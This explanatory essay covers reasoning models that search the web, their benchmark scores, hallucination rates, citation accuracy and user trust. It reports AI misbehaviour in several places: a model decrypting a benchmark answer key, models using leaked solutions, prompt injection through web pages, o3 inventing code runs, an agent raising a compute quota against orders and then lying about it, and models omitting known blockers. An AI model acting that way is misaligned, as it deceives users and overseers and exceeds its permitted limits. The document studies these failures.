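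For a model of this size, repeated searching helped only after training. Without training, both methods that searched repeatedly did worse than a single search. The trained model, Search-R1, beat the single search by an average of 16 percentage points on the four tests whose questions require several linked facts, and by 8 points on the three simpler tests.

This comparison somewhat favours Search-R1, which had trained on questions from two of the seven tests, while the single-search model had not. But Search-R1 also did better on the other five, so familiarity with the questions can't explain all of its advantage. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only 3 to 6 points over a single search. Search-R1 learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but its reward collapsed after many steps with GRPO, while training with PPO remained stable.

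OpenAI trained Deep Research on a similar principle with much harder tasks. Some tasks had reference answers and others had rubrics, and a reasoning model graded the responses against them. Through this training, Deep Research learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python and combine material from many websites. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, the product's leads, argued in an interview with Sequoia Capital that training directly for the desired outcome works much better than connecting models that were not optimised for the whole task.

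### What tools add to accuracy

With a Python interpreter and one attempt per problem, o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 and o4-mini scored 99.5%. Both reached 100% when OpenAI took the most common of eight answers. OpenAI says these results should not be compared with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

One of the 2025 problems asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. A contestant has to notice that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. With Python, a model can skip this algebra and test every base up to 10,000.

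Comparing the same model with and without tools gives a cleaner estimate of what the tools add. R&D World (2026) collected such scores from the companies' own documents for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Tools raised the score from 59.0% to 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5, from 49.8% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 41.4% to 52.2% for GPT-5.5, with larger gains for the models that scored lower without tools.

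Search helps more with plain facts. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, Deep Research answered 86% correctly and hallucinated on 13%. The figures were 55% and 20% for o1, and 50% and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that the 13% overstated Deep Research's hallucinations, because some answers marked wrong were more up to date than the answer key. For example, Deep Research might correctly list more of a celebrity's children than the key did.

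OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test persistent searching. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. According to InfoQ (2025), they typically combine several characteristics, each shared by many possible answers. For example, a question might ask for a novel from the 1990s whose author trained as a vet and whose narrator keeps a lighthouse. Many books fit each clue, but checking one book against all three takes a minute. AiNews reports that people given up to two hours per question solved 29.2% of the BrowseComp questions.

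| System | BrowseComp score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
| o1, no browsing | 9.9% |
| o3 with browsing | 49.7% |
| Deep Research | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

The GPT-4o and o1 scores come from AI Automation Hub's *OpenAI Open Sources BrowseComp* (2025). The scores for o3 through ChatGPT agent come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. OpenAI published the last four in September 2026.

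Giving GPT-4o a browser raised its score by barely a point, while o1 scored higher without one, presumably by reasoning from what it remembered to a plausible candidate. Deep Research combined reasoning with browsing and solved about half the questions. It was also specially trained to browse persistently, so the launch results don't show how much of its score came from reasoning and how much from that training. But o3, a general-purpose model, scored within two points of Deep Research.

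The small differences at the top of the table mean little. OpenRouter tested search budgets of 1, 5 and 25 turns in August 2026, and its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns. The 95% confidence interval, 86.2% to 91.3%, includes three of the four scores that OpenAI reported in September. Running several agents together makes a larger difference. According to R&D World, it raised Claude Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3%, eliminating nearly half of the remaining errors.

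BrowseComp measures the loop under favourable conditions, because a model can test each candidate answer against the clues and tell when it is right. There is no such check when a user asks which market a company should enter. A score above 90% is therefore weak evidence of how many claims in a long research report are correct.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A model with a browser can look up the answers to a test. When OpenAI tested o3 with browsing on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites where it had seen models cheat. It also had a reasoning model read each attempt in full and look for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, such as a grading key or a leaked solution. OpenAI counted attempts that turned up such pages as wrong. It allowed manuals, scholarly papers and other sources that a diligent person might consult, even if they contained the answer.

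A model that can search the web can find hints or answers to the test it is taking, as Deep Research did on some hacking exercises. In these "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to find a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and people often publish their solutions online. OpenAI recalculated the scores without the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions.

| Level | All attempts with browsing | After removing attempts with leaked help |
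| --- | --- | --- |
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After the correction, browsing gave no clear advantage over working offline. Almost all of the apparent benefit had come from reading other people's solutions.

Blocking known websites won't stop every workaround. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model recognised BrowseComp during a test and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later improved its detection and found 11 more unintended solutions in the multi-agent runs. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the cheating that Anthropic found in this check had barely inflated it.

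### Why checking matters over many steps

The rainfall question took six steps, and harder ones take dozens. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The same formula explains why models appeared to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but it assumes that the model never repairs a mistake.

Now let the model catch and repair four in five of its errors. Only one error in five survives, so the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In general, with an error rate e, a share c of errors repaired and n steps,

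success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Steps | No errors repaired | Four in five repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

With this much checking, a model can take 50 steps about as reliably as it could take 10 without it.

Tools make checking more effective because they bring in evidence from outside the network. A model that rereads its own reasoning may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, but a Python error message or a page with the wrong year in its heading doesn't depend on that reasoning. A graph in the launch post for Deep Research shows the pass rate on expert-level tasks rising with the maximum number of tool calls. Tool calls take time, though, and a Deep Research report took 5 to 30 minutes at launch.

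Checking can also introduce errors if the model "corrects" steps that were right. If it spoils 1% of its correct steps, the success rate over ten steps drops from 90% to 82%. At about 4%, checking no longer helps. The security company Pattern Labs saw a related problem when it tested o3 on hacking challenges. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the model sometimes mistook a minor setback for a serious failure and changed its entire strategy.

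The 90% figure also depends on errors being equally easy to catch wherever they occur, but some errors leave no sign in later steps.

### Poor and planted pages

OpenAI warned at launch that Deep Research might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Search-R1's training method may help explain why judging sources is hard to learn. Its model trained on Wikipedia alone, so it got little practice at rejecting unreliable websites. A reward for the final answer also doesn't penalise the model for relying on a bad page that happens to be right.

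A page can also be accurate but lack the information the user asked for. In one demonstration in the launch post, a user asks for the percentage of people in 20 countries who want to learn another language. Deep Research's entry for Japan comes close, with over 50% wanting to learn English. For the United States, it gives the 70% who regret losing their ability in a foreign language, and for Spain, the 88% who learned one at school. The table looks complete even though its rows measure different things. Deep Research labels interest in all three countries "High" and recommends markets partly on that basis.

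Some web pages contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden there in the hope that the model will follow them. This can work because the model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and nothing in its basic design forces it to follow only the user's request. An attacker might get the model to recommend a particular product, or to leak a password by including it in the address of a page the model visits.

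OpenAI tested Deep Research with five kinds of planted instruction, such as telling it to answer "hacked" or to advertise a website. Before OpenAI added protections, 30 of 986 text attacks and 18 of 161 attacks that involved images succeeded. After it trained the model to resist them, 1 of 985 text attacks and 1 of 181 image attacks succeeded. OpenAI also stopped the model from visiting web addresses the model had made up, to make it harder for a successful attack to send data out. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

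Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't protect it from planted falsehoods, because a fake review or an invented statistic contains no instructions. The model has to judge whether the claim is true, usually by looking for other sources.

### Wrong turns and shared errors

If the model had accepted the typical July rainfall in step 3, every later check would still have passed, because none of them tested that step. The areas would have been correct, the program would have run without errors, and the links would have led to real pages containing the quoted figures.

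Search can make an early mistake harder to notice, because a search engine looks for pages that match the query. Once Deep Research had connected the *Scientific Reports* papers to a meeting, it searched for that meeting by name. Even if the connection was wrong, the results would have been full of pages about that meeting.

Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in the record of earlier answers didn't cause thinking models to make more mistakes. But their task was keeping a running total, which the model could recalculate from the original list. A researcher who has misread the question has no such list to check. Since February 2026, users of Deep Research have been able to follow its progress and interrupt it, so someone who knows the subject at least has a chance to catch a mistake early.

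Checking a second source is the usual protection against an inaccurate page, and it works well if the sources are independent. If three sources are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single source, but the model still gets three pages that agree.

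Copying is common on the web, where news sites rewrite the same agency report and reference sites borrow from Wikipedia. Deep Research's language table has a small example, since its entries for Germany, France and Italy all rely on the same European average of 86%. The entries look like three separate findings, but a single average can't show how the countries differ.

More searching doesn't necessarily help, since it may only turn up more copies of the same claim. The model has to trace the claim to its origin, such as the survey an article cites, and then look for evidence that was collected independently. Users can now restrict Deep Research to websites they trust, which should keep out many rumours and fake pages, but it won't help when those sites all took their number from the same faulty table.

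## Which errors remain

Bad sources cause only some of the mistakes in a reasoning model's answers. The model may also make up a fact, report work it never did, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. Longer thinking reduces these errors much less than it reduces calculation mistakes, and reinforcement learning may have made some of them more common.

### Invented facts

When OpenAI launched o3, it reported results on PersonQA, its set of questions about people. The models apparently had to answer without searching.

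| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

(The last column is the remainder. The o1 figures differ from the 55% and 20% in the Deep Research system card, and OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, whose scores can shift.)

o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37, and o3 to only 8. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 answered, then 12 of its 29 extra answers were right and 17 were wrong. That accuracy of about 41% might be enough for someone trying to jog their memory, but not for someone who needs reliable facts, such as an obituary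 writer.

OpenAI said more research was needed to understand why o3 made more claims. OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini was that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

Reasoning models may hallucinate more or less than chat models. OpenAI asked several models for biographies of notable people, using prompts from a public test called FActScore, then had o3 list the factual claims in each response and check them on the web. When the models answered without browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. But gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that replaced o3 in August 2025, got only 3.7% of its claims wrong, so reasoning at length doesn't inevitably lead to more hallucination. OpenAI had made hallucination a focus of GPT-5's training, which appears to have helped.

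PersonQA also doesn't measure how models perform when they can search the web, as they can by default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that browsing cut o3's error rate on the biographies from 24.2% to 5.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%, a drop of roughly three-quarters in both cases.

Biographies are a narrow test, so OpenAI also used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, again with browsing on. The results come from its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

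| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main (the fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, yet on everyday questions it was no more reliable. About one response in five from either model contained a major error. gpt-5-thinking did much better, and not by saying less. It made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3, but only about 0.3 incorrect ones, compared with 1.1 for o3.

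A model with web access graded the claims. People who checked a sample agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that where they disagreed, the grader had usually caught errors the people missed. That is somewhat reassuring, but with this much disagreement, the grades are better for comparing models than for establishing any one model's exact error rate.

### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements nearly unavoidable and that later training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

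The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, in which the model only has to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements are true and half are errors. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms,

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

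The 2 is there because random guessing gets half of a true-or-false test wrong, while a model that generates statements can be wrong every time.

A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training data mention a person's birthday once or not at all, the model has little basis for telling the true date from the other 364. The proof implies that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

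A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench (a programming test) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

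DeepSeek's accuracy reward for R1-Zero had the same form as these tests. A model might make eight attempts at a question it can't really answer, saying it doesn't know in four and guessing in the other four, with one guess correct. Under GRPO, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The guesses average +0.38 and the abstentions −0.38, so training makes guessing more common. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, the two averages would swap and training would make abstaining more common.

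Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the test's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, one point for a right one and zero for "I don't know". The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. With t = 0.9, it costs nine. Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution is right for every use. A model that knows the threshold can adapt to it, and testers can check whether it does by varying t.

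SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, shows how much the penalty changes the ranking. OpenAI ran it without web access. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the penalty for a 50% threshold.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | +8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −1 |
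| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, to show what accuracy alone doesn't measure. o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, both models would score below 0, which is what a program would score by always replying "I don't know". gpt-5-thinking-mini was still a little too willing to guess, since it was wrong 54% of the time when it gave an answer.

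On PersonQA, o3 is 12 points more accurate than o1, but deducting a point for each wrong answer similarly reverses the ranking, with o1 ahead 31 to 26.

The comparison of the two small models also weakens the argument a little, because OpenAI accepted a slightly lower accuracy score in exchange for far fewer errors. Developers can therefore choose not to optimize for the standard tests. The paper gives a convincing reason for models to guess, but it doesn't test how much hallucination falls when the grading changes. Its three categories are also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They don't easily fit an answer like "some time in autumn", which is neither a right date nor a refusal, or a biography with forty true claims and one false one.

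Reasoning helps with some of these errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. A model that spells the word out first can count the letters. But it still has to search for a birthday it never learned, and if the search fails, grading answers only as right or wrong favours a guess over admitting that it doesn't know.

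Greater knowledge doesn't make it easier for a model to abstain. OpenAI points out that a small model with no Māori can safely decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This may partly explain o3's errors on PersonQA, since o3 had learned more than o1 about the people in the test and had more partly learned facts to get wrong.

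### Invented actions

In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of o3 before its release. The model had no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false. The researchers first noticed such claims in conversations they wrote by hand. They then had another AI model play the user and press o3 for details, and used software to search the transcripts for similar claims.

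In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, which it identified in one as a 2021 MacBook Pro. In another conversation, it gave a user a large number and said it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user objected that it wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The 71 transcripts show that the behaviour was repeatable, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers were steering conversations towards it.

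Earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also claimed to have used a code tool more often than the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Transluce suggested several causes. Some would apply to any language model. Text from the web is full of people describing code they ran, and a question such as "What did Python give you?" invites the model to play along. Other proposed causes are specific to reasoning models:

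- A reward for the final answer gives the model the same credit whether or not its account of how it got there is true.
- A model that has practised with a code tool may go on describing its use when the tool is missing.
- OpenAI's software removes the chain of thought from earlier turns of the conversation. If a user asks how o3 got its last answer, the model can't read what it did, so it has to admit that or produce a plausible story.

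Missing reasoning would explain the elaborate excuses, but not the initial false claim. Transluce could not inspect o3's training, so all of these causes are hypotheses. OpenAI has since acknowledged in its GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

A false report can also hide something the model did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an agent 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training job, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit and gave another explanation for the experiment's success. Apollo's tests set a goal and push the model hard to pursue it. They show that o3 and o4-mini could do this, but not that users should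 expect it in ordinary use.

For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to eliminate the problem through training. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. Some coding tasks required hardware or network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off the browser, made it return error codes, or removed an image that the user's question depended on. It then compared the model with o3.

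| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

When the image was removed, o3 still answered as if it could see it in almost nine out of ten cases. The improvement is large, but the first three tests closely resemble the situations in which OpenAI trained the new model. The gain was only nine points on AbstentionBench (last row), a public set of questions that are ambiguous, rest on false premises or have no answer. This suggests that much of the improvement does not extend to tasks unlike those used in training.

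Ordinary use is less extreme than these tests. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the chains of thought from a large sample of representative conversations, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. Some cases were minor, but with hundreds of millions of users, a 2% rate still means many misleading answers.

Another approach is to train models to report when they have broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for doing this, intended for cases where the output looks correct and a user would have no reason to check it.

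The problem has changed in the newest models but has not gone away. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from the safety overview that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, for example a missing file that prevented them from doing part of the job. OpenAI saw more of these omissions in two tests, and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the test for such omissions "Blocker Deception".

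An omission is harder to spot than an impossible claim, such as a model saying it ran code on a MacBook. If a model analyzes eleven monthly sales files and doesn't mention that the twelfth wouldn't open, the annual total will be wrong even if everything else in the report is true. It is encouraging that the extra instructions worked, because this shows that the models can report obstacles when told to. However, users of other software may not get the same protection.

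Mowshowitz doubts that the tests give a full picture. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model behaved more honestly when it recognised a test, the measured omission rate would be lower than the rate in practice.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation fails if the source doesn't exist, the details are wrong, or the source doesn't support the claim. Models working from memory are prone to the first two errors because an academic reference is an arbitrary combination of names, year, volume and page numbers that may have appeared only once in training. Without internet access, GPT-5 made up or garbled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o, according to the researcher Akari Asai, as quoted by Human Progress.

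A model that can browse can copy the address of a page it has just opened, so it cites made-up sources much less often. It can still cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. For example, a link to a page about typical July rainfall can look like a good source for a claim about rainfall in July 2023.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest audit of these errors in everyday chatbots. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in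 76% of its answers.

The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the products and did not compare reasoning with non-reasoning modes. Their study therefore shows how badly mainstream assistants with search could handle sources then, but not whether a model like o3 would have done better. News is also an unusually hard subject because the facts change daily and the assistant may find outdated reports.

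*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ordinary AI search and the deep-research modes that reason through many searches. It splits each answer into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The deep-research modes were less overconfident and could cite sources very thoroughly, but large shares of their statements still had no support. Their reports on debatable questions also tended to be one-sided.

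More reasoning brings more citations, but not necessarily better ones. The training reward may be part of the reason. If training checks only the final answer, as in Search-R1, the model isn't penalized for citing a link that doesn't support its sentence. A developer could also reward citation accuracy by having a grader open every link and compare it with the claim, but this is expensive for a report with dozens of links, and the grader can make mistakes.

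Spot checks offer limited protection against bad citations. Suppose a report has 40 citations and 80% are sound, the best figure in *DeepTRACE*, so eight are bad. A reader who checks five at random has about a 31% chance of finding none of them.

gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one respect. Using a monitor, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Omitting a citation is arguably better than linking to a source that doesn't support the claim, provided the reader notices the omission.

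### Current rates

Error rates on OpenAI's tests of ordinary conversations fell after GPT-5, but not steadily. Aigazine reports the figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

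GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than the model it replaced. An October 2025 update to GPT-5 also lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 46% to 44% and raised the hallucination rate from 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI.

Even when fewer than 1% of claims are wrong, a response with many claims can be likely to contain an error. If each of seven claims independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. For a long report with 200 such claims, the chance is about 80%.

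The table also shows why figures from different system cards can't be compared directly. GPT-5's own card gave gpt-5-thinking error rates of 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses. In the later card, its error rate for claims is a quarter as high and its error rate for responses is 50% higher. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the version of the model, so comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the original 4.5% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

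Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, abstains more readily. On ECLeKTic, a deliberately difficult test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card. It was therefore right about 33% of the time, for a score of roughly +21 per 100 questions if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one. When it did give an answer, it was wrong about 27% of the time.

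The same model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, ahead of the other Claude models in the comparison. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 6.5%. These figures can't show which of the two is safer to rely on, because a model that scores 6.5% could have declined to answer nearly all the other questions or made up answers to them.

Outsiders have less information about errors in OpenAI's newest generation. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes an internal hallucination benchmark, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that it provides "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. A smaller test gives a less precise error rate. Two errors in 100 answers are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, whereas 200 errors in 10,000 would narrow the range to between 1.7% and 2.3%.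 Test settings can also affect scores. Nearly three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs, according to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

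## Why users came to trust the answers

In everyday conversations with web search available, o3 made major errors about as often as GPT-4o. Yet within days of o3's release, at least one experienced user was ready to stop checking some of its answers. Because users don't see a model's error rate, they judge it by the answers they happen to check and by what comes with an answer, such as links, visible steps, a long wait or a fluent explanation. Some of these are much better guides to accuracy than others.

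### How far trust grew

Few people chose reasoning models at first. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Sam Altman released in August 2025, just after GPT-5's launch, on the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model each day. It rose from under 1% before GPT-5 to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan that already included o3 and similar models. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) took the low figures as a sign that many people weren't getting the most out of AI.

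The increase is weak evidence that trust grew, because GPT-5's router had started sending requests to the reasoning model whether or not the user asked for it. When OpenAI withdrew the router from its free and cheapest plans, those users went back to a fast model by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button, which cuts the thinking short. Users may choose a faster answer because they don't want to wait, even if they trust the slower one.

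Surveys cover chatbots in general rather than reasoning models. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily, a substantial increase since the summer of 2024. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. But The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 40% of the 5,119 people in the Pew survey expected AI to harm society. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Evidently many people use chatbots regularly without thinking them reliable, so usage is a poor measure of trust.

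*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some people saw the information presented as AI output, and others saw the same information presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less when they thought it came from AI. Trust in the AI version was higher among people with college degrees, people who had worked in technology, and frequent users of AI. The frequent users may have learned from experience that the answers were good, or they may have become frequent users because they already trusted AI. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, so the experiment didn't measure trust in reasoning models specifically.

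The protest over GPT-4o suggests that many users cared about things besides accuracy. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o made more factual errors than even the fast version of GPT-5. Yet when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users were confused and angry at losing models they had grown attached to, according to Fast Company. About a week later, OpenAI made GPT-4o a default option again for all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

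A protest shows that some people feel strongly, but not how many. Attachment also wasn't the only reason users complained. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. These users reasonably wanted to know which model they were getting from a tool they depended on.

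### One user's change of mind

The clearest account of growing trust is Willison's *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* (2025), published five days after o3's launch. For two and a half years, the feature he had most wanted from language models was web research. The systems of early 2023, such as Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, were promising, but they often made up details that weren't in the search results, so he couldn't trust anything they told him.

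The Deep Research products of early 2025 impressed Simon Willison, but he didn't want to wait several minutes for a ten-page report. o3 and o4-mini gave him useful answers much sooner because they ran searches while reasoning. He hadn't yet spotted a hallucination, and he rarely felt like shouting "no, don't search for that!" at the screen. He guessed that earlier systems had failed because the web is full of junk, and that the new models were the first that weren't too easily fooled by it.

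His favourite example was some code that used an outdated Google library. He pasted the code into ChatGPT and asked o4-mini to find the recommended replacement, read the documentation and make the change. He didn't look up the new library's name himself. The model ran several searches, thought for 21 seconds and wrote a new version that worked.

Willison could judge this result by running the code, but he had no such test for most factual questions, so he relied partly on seeing the searches. He asked both o3 and Google's Gemini app for his own latest post. o3 found a post from that week, and ChatGPT displayed the two searches it had run. Gemini named an article from March and didn't show its searches. Because they were hidden, Willison wrote, "I just don't trust it."

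A reader can compare the list of searches with the question and may notice that the model looked for the wrong thing. If someone asks about rainfall in July 2023 and the only query is "July rainfall California", the results may be for a different year. The reader can't tell from the list whether the model read the pages correctly.

Willison still expected mistakes. He concluded that he might now trust the models enough to skip his own fact-checking when the stakes were low.

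His report of spotting no hallucinations is weaker evidence than it sounds. In OpenAI's later test on everyday prompts, 22% of o3's responses contained a major error. At that rate, ten responses in a row would all be free of major errors about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰). His questions may have been easier than average for o3, or he may have missed some errors. A user who checks less also finds fewer mistakes, which can make checking less look justified.

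Other early users distrusted o3. Some complained that it brought back the fabrications of early GPT-4, and a few called it a liar because its reasoning summaries seemed to show it planning a false answer. Others objected that a model can answer one prompt falsely and another correctly without planning to deceive. Transluce's transcripts of invented code runs support the complaint about fabrication, but they don't contradict Willison's experience, because he mostly asked questions that o3 could answer by searching, and it was much more accurate with web access.

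In September 2025, Willison called GPT-5 Thinking "shockingly good at search" (collected in Willison, 2026). The next day, he tried Google's AI Mode and found its results very good too. But it showed only that it was "running 5 searches", without listing them, and he wrote that this kind of secrecy damages his trust. He wanted to see the searches even when he liked the answers.

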